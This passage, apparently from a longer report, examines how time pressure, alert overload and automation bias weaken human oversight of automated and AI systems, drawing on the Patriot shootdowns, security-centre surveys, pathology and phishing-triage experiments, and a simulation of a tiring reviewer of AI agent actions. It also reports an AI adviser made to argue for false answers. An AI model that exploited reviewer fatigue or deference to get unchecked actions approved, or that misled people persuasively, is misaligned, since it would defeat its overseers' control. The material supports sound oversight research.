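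Suppose the menu offers two ways to cut off the intruder, and one leaves a hidden route back in. The director's instincts are no help with this, so her choice will be no better than random.

If the options are "presumably excellent", as Drexler calls them, a random pick does little damage, but the drift argument is about who controls the result. A human who chooses by gut keeps real authority when the options sacrifice different things and she already knows which she would sacrifice first. When they differ in technical details she has no time to check, the authority lies with whoever tested the option-writing system before the emergency, or with the system itself if nobody did.

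### Leventov's objection about decision cycles

*The Open Agency Model*, Drexler's 2023 update of the services model, calls this combination of human direction and AI services an "open agency". Roman Leventov raised a broader objection in a comment on it. He expects people to build powerful unified agents anyway, because such agents will be economically and militarily attractive. Some may go rogue, and defenders will then have to keep up with them.

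Leventov describes the problem using the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the fighter pilot John Boyd formalised. An open agency would take longer to complete each cycle than a unified agent. If the agent needs 30 seconds per cycle and the open agency needs 10 minutes, the agent can act 20 times before the agency responds to its first move. Leventov therefore favours "guardian" agents, unified systems with the right values that could match a hostile agent's pace. He acknowledges that how much the delay would matter is debatable.

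The delay would matter less than it appears to from these numbers if only some decisions had to wait for a person. Drexler's tactical systems could respond at machine speed under an approved strategy, while people revised that strategy more slowly. The objection would then apply mainly to changes of strategy, and it would be stronger the more often a fast opponent could make the current strategy useless. Drexler also wants the defences in place beforehand, which should lengthen the time until harm.

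A later comment in the same discussion is harder to answer. A unified agent keeps the whole operational picture in one place, so its actions on different fronts fit together, while separate services may each be fast but work from different pictures. A single service could assemble the picture for all of them, but it would then have a great deal of influence over what the others do.

Guardian agents might win the race, but relying on them would give up the human direction that the services model is meant to preserve. People would choose a guardian's values when they built it, and the guardian would make the decisions after that.

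### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence has combined human-approved rules with very fast responses for decades. The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for fighting off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot covers a lower and much busier part of the sky, where its software is more likely to mistake one object for another.

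During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot system displayed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, flying straight at the battery. The aircraft did not reply to an electronic identification request. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, and they launched a missile. The summary doesn't name the mode the battery was in.

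The crew broke no rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence. The British board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms.

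Because the crew assumed that the missile was real, they had only a minute to find out whether it was. Waiting would have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the crew if the missile had been real.

Extra time might not have been enough, given how little the crew could see. The board listed several other causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado.
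- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the identification systems that coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's equipment for another had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning.
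- The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for where the Patriot batteries were and which way they were likely to fire.

After this shootdown, commanders tried to give people a chance to check a target before the system fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

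The officer had approved a launch without knowing it. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unwarranted because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the operators responsible either.

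The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped them all. However, the board found that largely automatic operation, by crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If the software mistook only one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a fifth of its targets would then be friendly aircraft, which is roughly what happened.

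The shootdowns expose a gap in Drexler's argument that human-approved strategies can include prompt responses. People had time to decide that a battery should defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, and that decision was reasonable. But they could not decide in advance whether a particular track would be such a missile. The software and a crew trained to trust it had to judge that. The friendly aircraft were unexpected, but the system misidentified them as threats covered by the rules, so the rules sped up the response when they should have held it back.

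A more flexible rule might not help, because it would leave more of the unusual cases to the system's judgment. Surprises may also be more common in security than Drexler expects, since attackers look for cases that the defenders' rules do not cover.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its approval for every shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to be practical. The requirement restored human control over the system but made it nearly useless for its main job. Fortunately, Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles.

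Hawley blames the Army's preparation more than the shortage of time. He warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, but after the 1991 Gulf War the Army put less experienced people in its crews and trained them less. An Army general later described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated system", whatever its formal mode. He is no longer sure what training would be adequate for this job. Even so, he supports automatic operation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

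Preparation also mattered in a more recent case. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and nobody died. Janes reports that the Navy's investigation pointed to a lack of joint training and cohesion in the carrier group, and to crew members who failed to challenge the mistake forcefully enough.

### Does haste make people defer?

The Patriot crews were short of time and also trained to trust the software, so their case doesn't show how much each one mattered. An experiment can separate the two influences, as in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), which asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with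 a 10-second countdown.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for a common kind of DNA test. They then counted the cases in which an expert had been right alone but was wrong when assisted by an incorrect AI estimate. This happened in 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, or about 7%, split evenly between the 280 made with the countdown and the 280 made without it.

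The 7% figure probably understates how easily wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But people do not always give the same answer when they judge an image twice, so some of the experts' 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. The study had no group that repeated the task without the AI.

Time pressure seemed to make these errors worse. The experts' final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points in the 19 cases with a countdown, compared with 19 points in the 19 cases without one. But individual errors varied so much that a gap this size between such small groups could easily be due to chance.

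There is firmer evidence that the experts leaned more on the AI when they were hurried. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

distance moved from the first estimate ÷ (distance moved + distance still left to the AI's estimate).

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so her reliance is 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

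Some of this extra reliance may have been reasonable. The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Someone who has only ten seconds to look makes a less reliable estimate and has more reason to use the AI's. This becomes a problem when she can't tell which of the AI's estimates are bad, and the AI was substantially wrong on about half of these images.

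The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the claim that time pressure makes people defer to AI. Hurried experts gave the AI somewhat more weight, but they abandoned correct judgments no more often than unhurried ones did. With only 19 such cases in each condition, the true rate under pressure could plausibly be anywhere from about half to almost double the rate without it, so the equal counts do not rule out an effect. Of the earlier experiments that Rosbach and colleagues cite, some found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less.

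The 19 reversals without a countdown suggest that allowing more time is not enough to ensure that humans really make the decisions. Those experts could look for as long as they wanted and still gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The countdown may also be a poor stand-in for pressure at work. The researchers note that pathologists usually have to hurry because many other cases are waiting, with no set time limit for each.

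## Alert volume and the limits of human attention

Security analysts work under the same kind of pressure. While an analyst spends 12 minutes checking the accounts clerk's incident, the next alert sits unread. This would hardly matter on a day with ten alerts, but most centres receive far more.

### How many alerts there are

The figure of 4,484 alerts a day, which people still quote, comes from Vectra AI's *2023 State of Threat Detection* (2023), for which a research firm surveyed 2,000 analysts at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The analysts said they could not deal with 67% of the alerts and estimated that 83% were false positives, meaning alerts not caused by an attack. If five analysts shared those 4,484 alerts and worked eight hours without a break, they would have about 32 seconds for each alert.

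That figure is now out of date. Vectra AI (2026) surveyed 1,450 practitioners, managers and other decision-makers. According to Techzine, the average number of alerts fell from 3,832 a day in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, which would give the same five analysts 48 seconds per alert. But 63% of alerts still went unaddressed, so the number that people dealt with also fell, from about 1,480 a day in 2023 to about 1,110. Newer tools may be merging related alerts into one, which then takes longer to examine. The two surveys also asked different kinds of people.

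CIO Dive describes a similar survey that the Ponemon Institute conducted for Crogl, which sells AI for security work. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports another for Prophet Security, a competitor.

| Survey | Respondents | Alerts per day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, as reported by Techzine | 1,450 security professionals | 2,992 on average | 63% |
| Ponemon for Crogl, as reported by CIO Dive | 649 IT and security practitioners in North America | 4,330 on average | 63% |
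| Prophet Security, as reported by Kohgadai | 250 security leaders and practitioners | about 100 (median), nearly 1,000 (mean) | 28% on average |

All three companies sell products for handling alerts, so they have a commercial interest in large backlogs. Respondents reported the numbers themselves, and nobody checked them against logs. Averages can also mislead. In Prophet Security's survey, half the organisations receive about 100 alerts a day or fewer, but the largest raise the mean to nearly ten times that.

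Even 100 alerts can be too many. The same respondents said a thorough investigation takes a median of 45 minutes. At that rate, 100 investigations would take 75 hours, which is more than nine analysts could work in a day. About a third of the centres have fewer than ten full-time analysts.

Some "investigated" alerts can't have received anything like 45 minutes. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports that the average organisation in the Crogl survey has seven people managing its 4,330 alerts. If they investigate 37%, or about 1,600, in an eight-hour day, they have just over two minutes for each. Either software does much of the work, or "investigated" often means somebody glanced at the alert and closed it.

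Recent surveys are less informative about what share of alerts are false. In one commissioned by the security company Illumio and covered in Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Extent to Which Cybersecurity Teams Are Drowning in Alerts* (2025), teams spent an average of 14.1 hours a week on false positives. *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) found that false positives were the leading operational burden.

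Logs give a better answer. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from the nine-person security centre of a supercomputing facility in Illinois. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. For 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022, the researchers worked out the causes as far as they could:

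| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has an innocent explanation, such as a security scan the organisation ordered itself. Only 1,114 alerts, about one in 13,000, came from successful attacks, and a single break-in through a badly configured database produced 1,101 of them. In another case, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which set off one alert on a day with 24,921 alerts.

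Researchers worldwide can connect to parts of the facility's network, so it probably attracts more scanning than an ordinary company's. The 24% of alerts that are unknown could include unnoticed attacks. But even if the true share of successful attacks were a hundred times higher, 99 of every 100 alerts would still be about something else.

### Why analysts ignore whole classes of alerts

Because attacks are rare, most alerts would be false even if the detection tools were very good. Suppose a tool monitors a million events, of which 100 belong to attacks, and it flags 99% of the attack events and 1% of the harmless ones. That gives 99 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alert has about a 1% chance of finding an attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* notes that the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson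 described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection more than two decades ago.

An alert is worth investigating if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that it is real, *L* is the loss that an investigation would prevent and *c* is the cost of the analyst's time. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and an investigation costs $50. Then *p* has to be above one in 2,000. If one alert in 20,000 is real for some class of alerts, such as warnings about an old version of Java, each investigation costs $50 and prevents an expected loss of $5.

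If that class produces 4,000 alerts a day, ignoring it means missing a real attack every five days on average. But investigating all of them would cost $1 million over those five days and save $100,000. The analysts are right to ignore the class, even though they know it contains attacks. Checking it would have to be much cheaper to be worthwhile, which is a good reason to buy software that does it.

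In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security centres. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the alarms were false positives but that the team still had to look at them. On further questioning, most of these alarms turned out to be benign triggers. For example, one centre's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off because a real attack would have matched it too.

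An analyst who knows about the furniture can dismiss these alarms in a second and will nearly always be right, because she is relying on something true she has learned about the customer. Alert fatigue begins when analysts stop relying on such knowledge to dismiss alarms. After thousands of false alarms, they trust the tool less, react more slowly and may dismiss an alarm because it looks like the others.

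The researchers give the example of the American retailer Target. In 2013 attackers installed malware on its network to steal customers' card details. A new $1.6 million detection tool raised an alarm, and Target's security team in Bangalore passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that function. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is a common choice, because security centres that see many false alarms don't want software to interrupt the business because of one.

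Analysts can also judge an alarm correctly without knowing what caused it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 analysts six cases built from real alarms at their own centre. The analysts correctly classified 83% of the cases as true or false alarms, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. More experienced or more confident analysts did not explain the alarms better. The study is small and covers one centre, but its results are consistent with people learning which alarms are usually harmless without learning why. That knowledge fails when an attacker triggers one of those alarms.

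### Which tool functions shift control

Overload can lead to two opposite failures, ignoring a tool's output (disuse) and approving it without checking (rubber-stamping). The same person may do both in one morning, dismissing 300 Java warnings unread and then approving 40 verdicts from an AI triage tool just as quickly.

Disuse gives a tool no control as long as the tool only displays alerts. Three common functions change this.

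Ranking puts the most suspicious alerts at the top of the queue. The seven people in the Crogl survey get through about 1,600 of 4,330 alerts, so ranking determines which 2,700 they never see as well as the order in which they read the rest. However carefully they judge the alerts they open, they have no control over the others. The less they can read, the more the outcome depends on the ranking. According to the same survey of alert screening, overloaded analysts often skim by severity and rely heavily on the tools' severity scores.

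This may be a good trade-off. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) discusses an analysis of 25 million alerts in which nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began with an alert that a tool had rated low-severity or informational. The article presents this as a serious gap, about 54 missed threats a year at an average organisation, but the ratings were high enough in the other 99% of incidents. At that rate, an average organisation would have about 5,400 confirmed incidents a year, whereas the supercomputing centre recorded 11 successful attacks in four years, so most of these incidents must be much less serious than a successful break-in. The remaining danger is that an attacker who learns what the tool rates as low can act in ways that trigger only low-rated alerts.

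Suppression hides alerts before anyone sees them. An engineer who writes a rule to hide Java warnings from ten old machines that are about to be scrapped has made a decision and can reverse it. If the software instead learns from a year of dismissals that analysts don't care about Java warnings, and starts hiding them everywhere, a habit that people fell into because they were busy becomes a policy that no one chose. The analysts are also less likely to change their minds, because they no longer see the warnings.

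People make some of these decisions themselves because they are short of staff. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% of respondents had switched off a detection rule, or said they might, because they couldn't investigate the alerts it produced. Kohgadai points out that this makes the backlog look smaller than it is, since an alert that never appears isn't counted as uninvestigated.

Suppression can also destroy evidence. The supercomputing centre's software merged many scanning alerts from one attacker into a single summary and left out which machines the attacker had scanned. At first, Yang and colleagues could identify the target in only 7.5 million of the 14.4 million alerts. They recovered many of the others from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

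The third function, automatic closure, gives an alert a verdict and removes it from the queue. An ignored alert normally stays open, so someone with spare time might still review it. Once software has closed it as harmless, nobody has a reason to look, and the verdict stands as if a person had approved it.

Requiring a person to confirm each closure prevents this only if the person can keep up. Kohgadai found that 57% of organisations using AI in their security centres require a human to review every verdict before closure. Only 30% of the AI users said that the verdicts match an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time, and another 44% put the agreement between 70% and 89%. If a tool with 80% agreement issues 1,000 verdicts a day, the reviewers have to find 200 that an experienced analyst would dispute. If they have 30 seconds for each verdict, they will probably approve most of those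 200. The tool then decides most closures in practice, even though a person reviews every one.

A high volume of alerts is a reason to automate these functions, but it doesn't require giving a tool much control or discretion. The supercomputing centre also uses a system that automatically blocks the internet addresses behind certain alerts. Yang (2024) reports that the system handled about 6 million of the 14 million alerts in the later period. Nearly all of these concerned outsiders scanning the network for weaknesses, and the system can only block their addresses temporarily. People could not have handled that volume by hand, and they gave up little control by letting a simple rule do it.

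Control can also shift without any of these functions. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) found that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine-learning tools at work, while only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Most of the others use AI individually, without consistent checks. An analyst with 200 alerts to clear might paste one into a chatbot, read a confident explanation and close the alert under her own name. The decision would look like hers to her manager, and no setting would show that software had made it.

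### A model of a reviewer who tires

If people are rubber-stamping actions, asking them to approve more may make things worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tests this by simulating a person who reviews an AI coding agent's actions. A software guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions go ahead, and escalates the others to the reviewer, who can stop them.

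The reviewer starts out perfect and gets worse with each action beyond a certain capacity. The probability that she recognises a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity)),

where load is the number of actions she has reviewed so far. With a capacity of 25:

- At a load of 25, she has not exceeded her capacity, so *r* = 1.
- At a load of 45, she is 20 over, so *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6.
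- At a load of 65, she is 40 over, so *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2.

After that she stays at 0.2, catching one dangerous action in five however many more she sees.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. When the guard escalated all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best result came from escalating 80 actions (64%), which reduced that share to 42%. The reviewer stopped about 48 dangerous actions instead of about 36 because she had fewer actions to review.

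Escalating too little is also bad, since the guard then lets dangerous actions through itself. The best rate depends on how much the reviewer can handle:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

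No human took part in the simulation. Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way, and says the result follows from that assumption. One person labelled the actions, and other people might have labelled many of them differently. When Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately.

Turan's formula may overestimate how often reviewers refuse dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of professional testers refused a clearly dangerous command, a lower rate than the formula predicts for even the most exhausted reviewer. But the formula also leaves out recovery, so it may underestimate reviewers who take breaks.

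The order of the actions matters too. In the model, low-risk actions do harm when they reach the reviewer early and use up her attention before a dangerous one arrives. An extra action at the end of the queue does no harm, because she has already reviewed everything else. If the guard could sort all 125 actions and show her the riskiest first, escalating everything would be at least as safe as escalating some. But a coding agent usually waits for permission before it continues, so nobody can sort the whole day's actions in advance. Where sorting is possible, as with a backlog of alerts, the sorting software determines which cases the reviewer sees before she tires.

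If real reviewers tire in roughly this way, anyone who wants to keep people in charge faces an awkward choice. At the best setting for a capacity of 25, the guard alone decides 45 of the 125 actions. The reviewer has formal authority over fewer actions, but she has more real authority because she can think about the ones she still sees.

### Showing a busy operator less

Turan's best escalation rate stays fixed while the guard is running, but a proposal for submarines would adjust the rate to how busy the crew is. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) consider a sailor who operates the combat control system and also monitors security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices. The sailor can fix some of the problems at sea, but others need a shipyard, and some alerts will never clear because they result from how the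 system was installed. The researchers expect the sailor to stop believing the display.

The proposed software would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already records. It would rate workload as high if there is a torpedo in the water, or if the boat is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 other vessels or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. It would rate workload as low during training or when the boat is deep. The crew would not have to wear sensors, which would be unwelcome on watch and might not work reliably.

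An AI system would analyse each alert first and write out its reasoning. The software would then choose one of four treatments, depending on the estimated risk and on how much attention the crew can spare:

- handle the alert automatically and log it
- ask the sailor to check the single riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- ask the sailor to check all of the reasoning
- send the case to specialists on shore, if the boat can communicate

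As workload rises, an alert has to be more serious to reach the sailor. Conklin and colleagues estimate the boat's exposure to attack separately, because the crew may be busiest when an intrusion would do the most damage. If the boat is evading a torpedo with no outside connection, workload is high and exposure is low, so the software holds back minor alerts. During a routine communications period, workload is low and exposure is high, so the sailor sees more of them. When both are high, the choice depends on how important the alert is and whether help from shore is available.

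This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it lets software do the rationing. The designers would choose rules such as the limit of 15 vessels in advance, so that part is pre-authorisation. The risk of a particular alert is much harder to estimate beforehand. If the software's estimate is wrong while the crew is busy, the sailor may never learn that there was anything to decide.

The proposal is a design, and nobody has tested its central claim that the submarine's data can predict when people will review alerts badly. The researchers admit that the system could cause the problem it is meant to solve, because handling more alerts automatically under load "can train the operator to rubber-stamp". A sailor might stop ignoring the display once it is less noisy, but then trust it too much. The researchers would therefore log every alert the software handled alone and periodically force the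 sailor to review some of them, which would use a little of the attention the system saved.

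## Automation bias and the evidence on human deference

A sailor who trusted a quieter display too much would be showing automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following the tool's wrong advice. For example, the software watching the accounts clerk's laptop might wrongly report an infection, and the analyst might isolate the laptop even though the incident page shows that the company's own IT staff installed the script. She would make an error of omission if she missed a problem because the tool missed it. For example, the software might raise no alert about the rule hiding the bank's messages, and she might overlook that rule in a log she is already reading.

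Experiments on automation bias give participants access to the evidence they need, so these experiments can't measure the control a tool gains by choosing what people see. If software suppresses an alert, the analyst who never receives it hasn't shown any bias, because she had nothing to judge.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than one should. A complacent analyst doesn't open the log. An analyst who opens it, reads the contrary evidence and still sides with the tool shows automation bias without complacency. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study may have done this when they abandoned correct judgments for wrong AI advice.

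### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Psychologists first studied these errors in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the instrument monitoring. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the participants as 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students could check it against their instruments.

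Students who relied on the computer responded to only 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students who had only the instruments responded to 97% of them. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

A related report, *Automation*, argues that the students were not simply inattentive, because people who faced the same events without the computer caught them. It also found that the computer modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly. A tool can therefore improve people's performance on most cases while making them worse at catching its mistakes.

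Results from students in a basic simulator are a poor guide to how professionals behave. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the wider research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not eliminate complacency. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent automation bias, and people working in teams showed it too. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

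### Why people follow a tool

The simplest explanation is that following a tool saves effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took more work. Those with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. The first result fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which an overseer investigates less when investigating takes more effort.

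It also helps account for the mixed effects of explanations. The research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews suggests that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out alone. Otherwise it may only make the answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

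Divided attention is another cause of deference. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to steer, manage fuel and monitor an automated system at the same time. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had been consistently reliable were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation had varied. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures easily. A security analyst with a long queue has to divide attention between tasks nearly all the time.

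That experiment also points to learned trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found the same pattern more widely, with people making more automation bias errors when a tool is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which checking becomes less worthwhile as the tool improves.

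People may trust language models from the start and need evidence to stop. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss difficult reasoning questions with an AI adviser. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, even if it was false. In the first experiment, each of 123 students had four conversations and learned the correct answer after each one. In a fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded 95% of students if it had been right all four times, and 61% if it had been wrong all four times.

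The students had little confidence on these questions, which made them easy to persuade. People can't learn whom to trust unless they find out whether the advice was right. Across all four experiments, students who received feedback followed a historically accurate model 67% of the time and an inaccurate one 21% of the time. Students without feedback followed the accurate model 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48% of the time, and Jones and colleagues concluded that a good record gave the model no advantage.

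Defenders get this feedback unevenly. If a tool wrongly isolates the clerk's laptop, the clerk will probably ring within minutes. If it wrongly closes an alert as harmless, the analyst may learn of the mistake months later or never. She should therefore learn to doubt the tool's alarms much faster than its decisions to close alerts.

People can also feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a computer. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with professional pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors, but pilots who felt personally accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may simply have been more careful, so the result does not prove that a stronger sense of responsibility would help the others.

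*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests two reasons why language models may make deference worse than older tools did. Their fluent explanations make their advice more credible, and they sound equally assured on every subject. An analyst who has seen a model explain shell commands very well will notice no change in tone when it guesses about an obscure payroll system.

### Finding the mistakes of an AI agent

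Most AI agents keep a record of their steps so that people can check their work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how well people use these records. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology company and an agent called Magentic-UI, which performs tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer.

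The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct result, since the agent can still copy the wrong price from the right website.

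The third study compared the full record plus the checklist against the ordinary record alone. Every participant used both versions, judging two correct and two incorrect answers with each. Effect sizes in the table are Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Ordinary record | With checklist | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
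|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken when finding an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, out of 7, when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Judging by the averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary record. So the checklist probably made checking faster and made participants more confident when they were wrong, but it did not help them find more errors. With so few participants, though, even the large effect on confidence is uncertain.

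These studies had no group that did the tasks without an agent, so they can't separate automation bias from the difficulty of checking. They do show that checking is hard. In the third study, participants missed 11 of 24 errors even though they spent nearly four minutes on each answer, could look anything up and knew that their job was to judge the result.

### Security analysts and a phishing agent

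An experiment at Microsoft comes much closer to the work of real defenders. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional security analysts to sort 25 emails each into malicious and harmless. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening dangerous files. One group of 56 analysts saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's triage agent, with the suspected threats at the front of the queue. A control group of 52 worked without the agent. The remaining 59 got the agent's ordering without knowing that the agent had produced it.

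The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict. The table shows how often analysts called each type of email malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
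| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless (wrong) | 54% | 83% |

"Malicious" verdicts had little effect on the analysts' answers, and the differences of six percentage points could easily be chance. Analysts who saw the verdicts also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did. Bono reasonably concludes that they weren't accepting these verdicts without checking them.

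When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email "harmless", analysts missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the control group. This is a large increase in a serious error among professionals, though the estimate rests on one such email per person.

The analysts had some reason to defer. Bono had told them, accurately, that 95% of "harmless" verdicts were correct. They earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. An analyst who couldn't tell whether an email was malicious would earn an average of 0.95 points by agreeing with a "harmless" verdict and 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 points by rejecting it.

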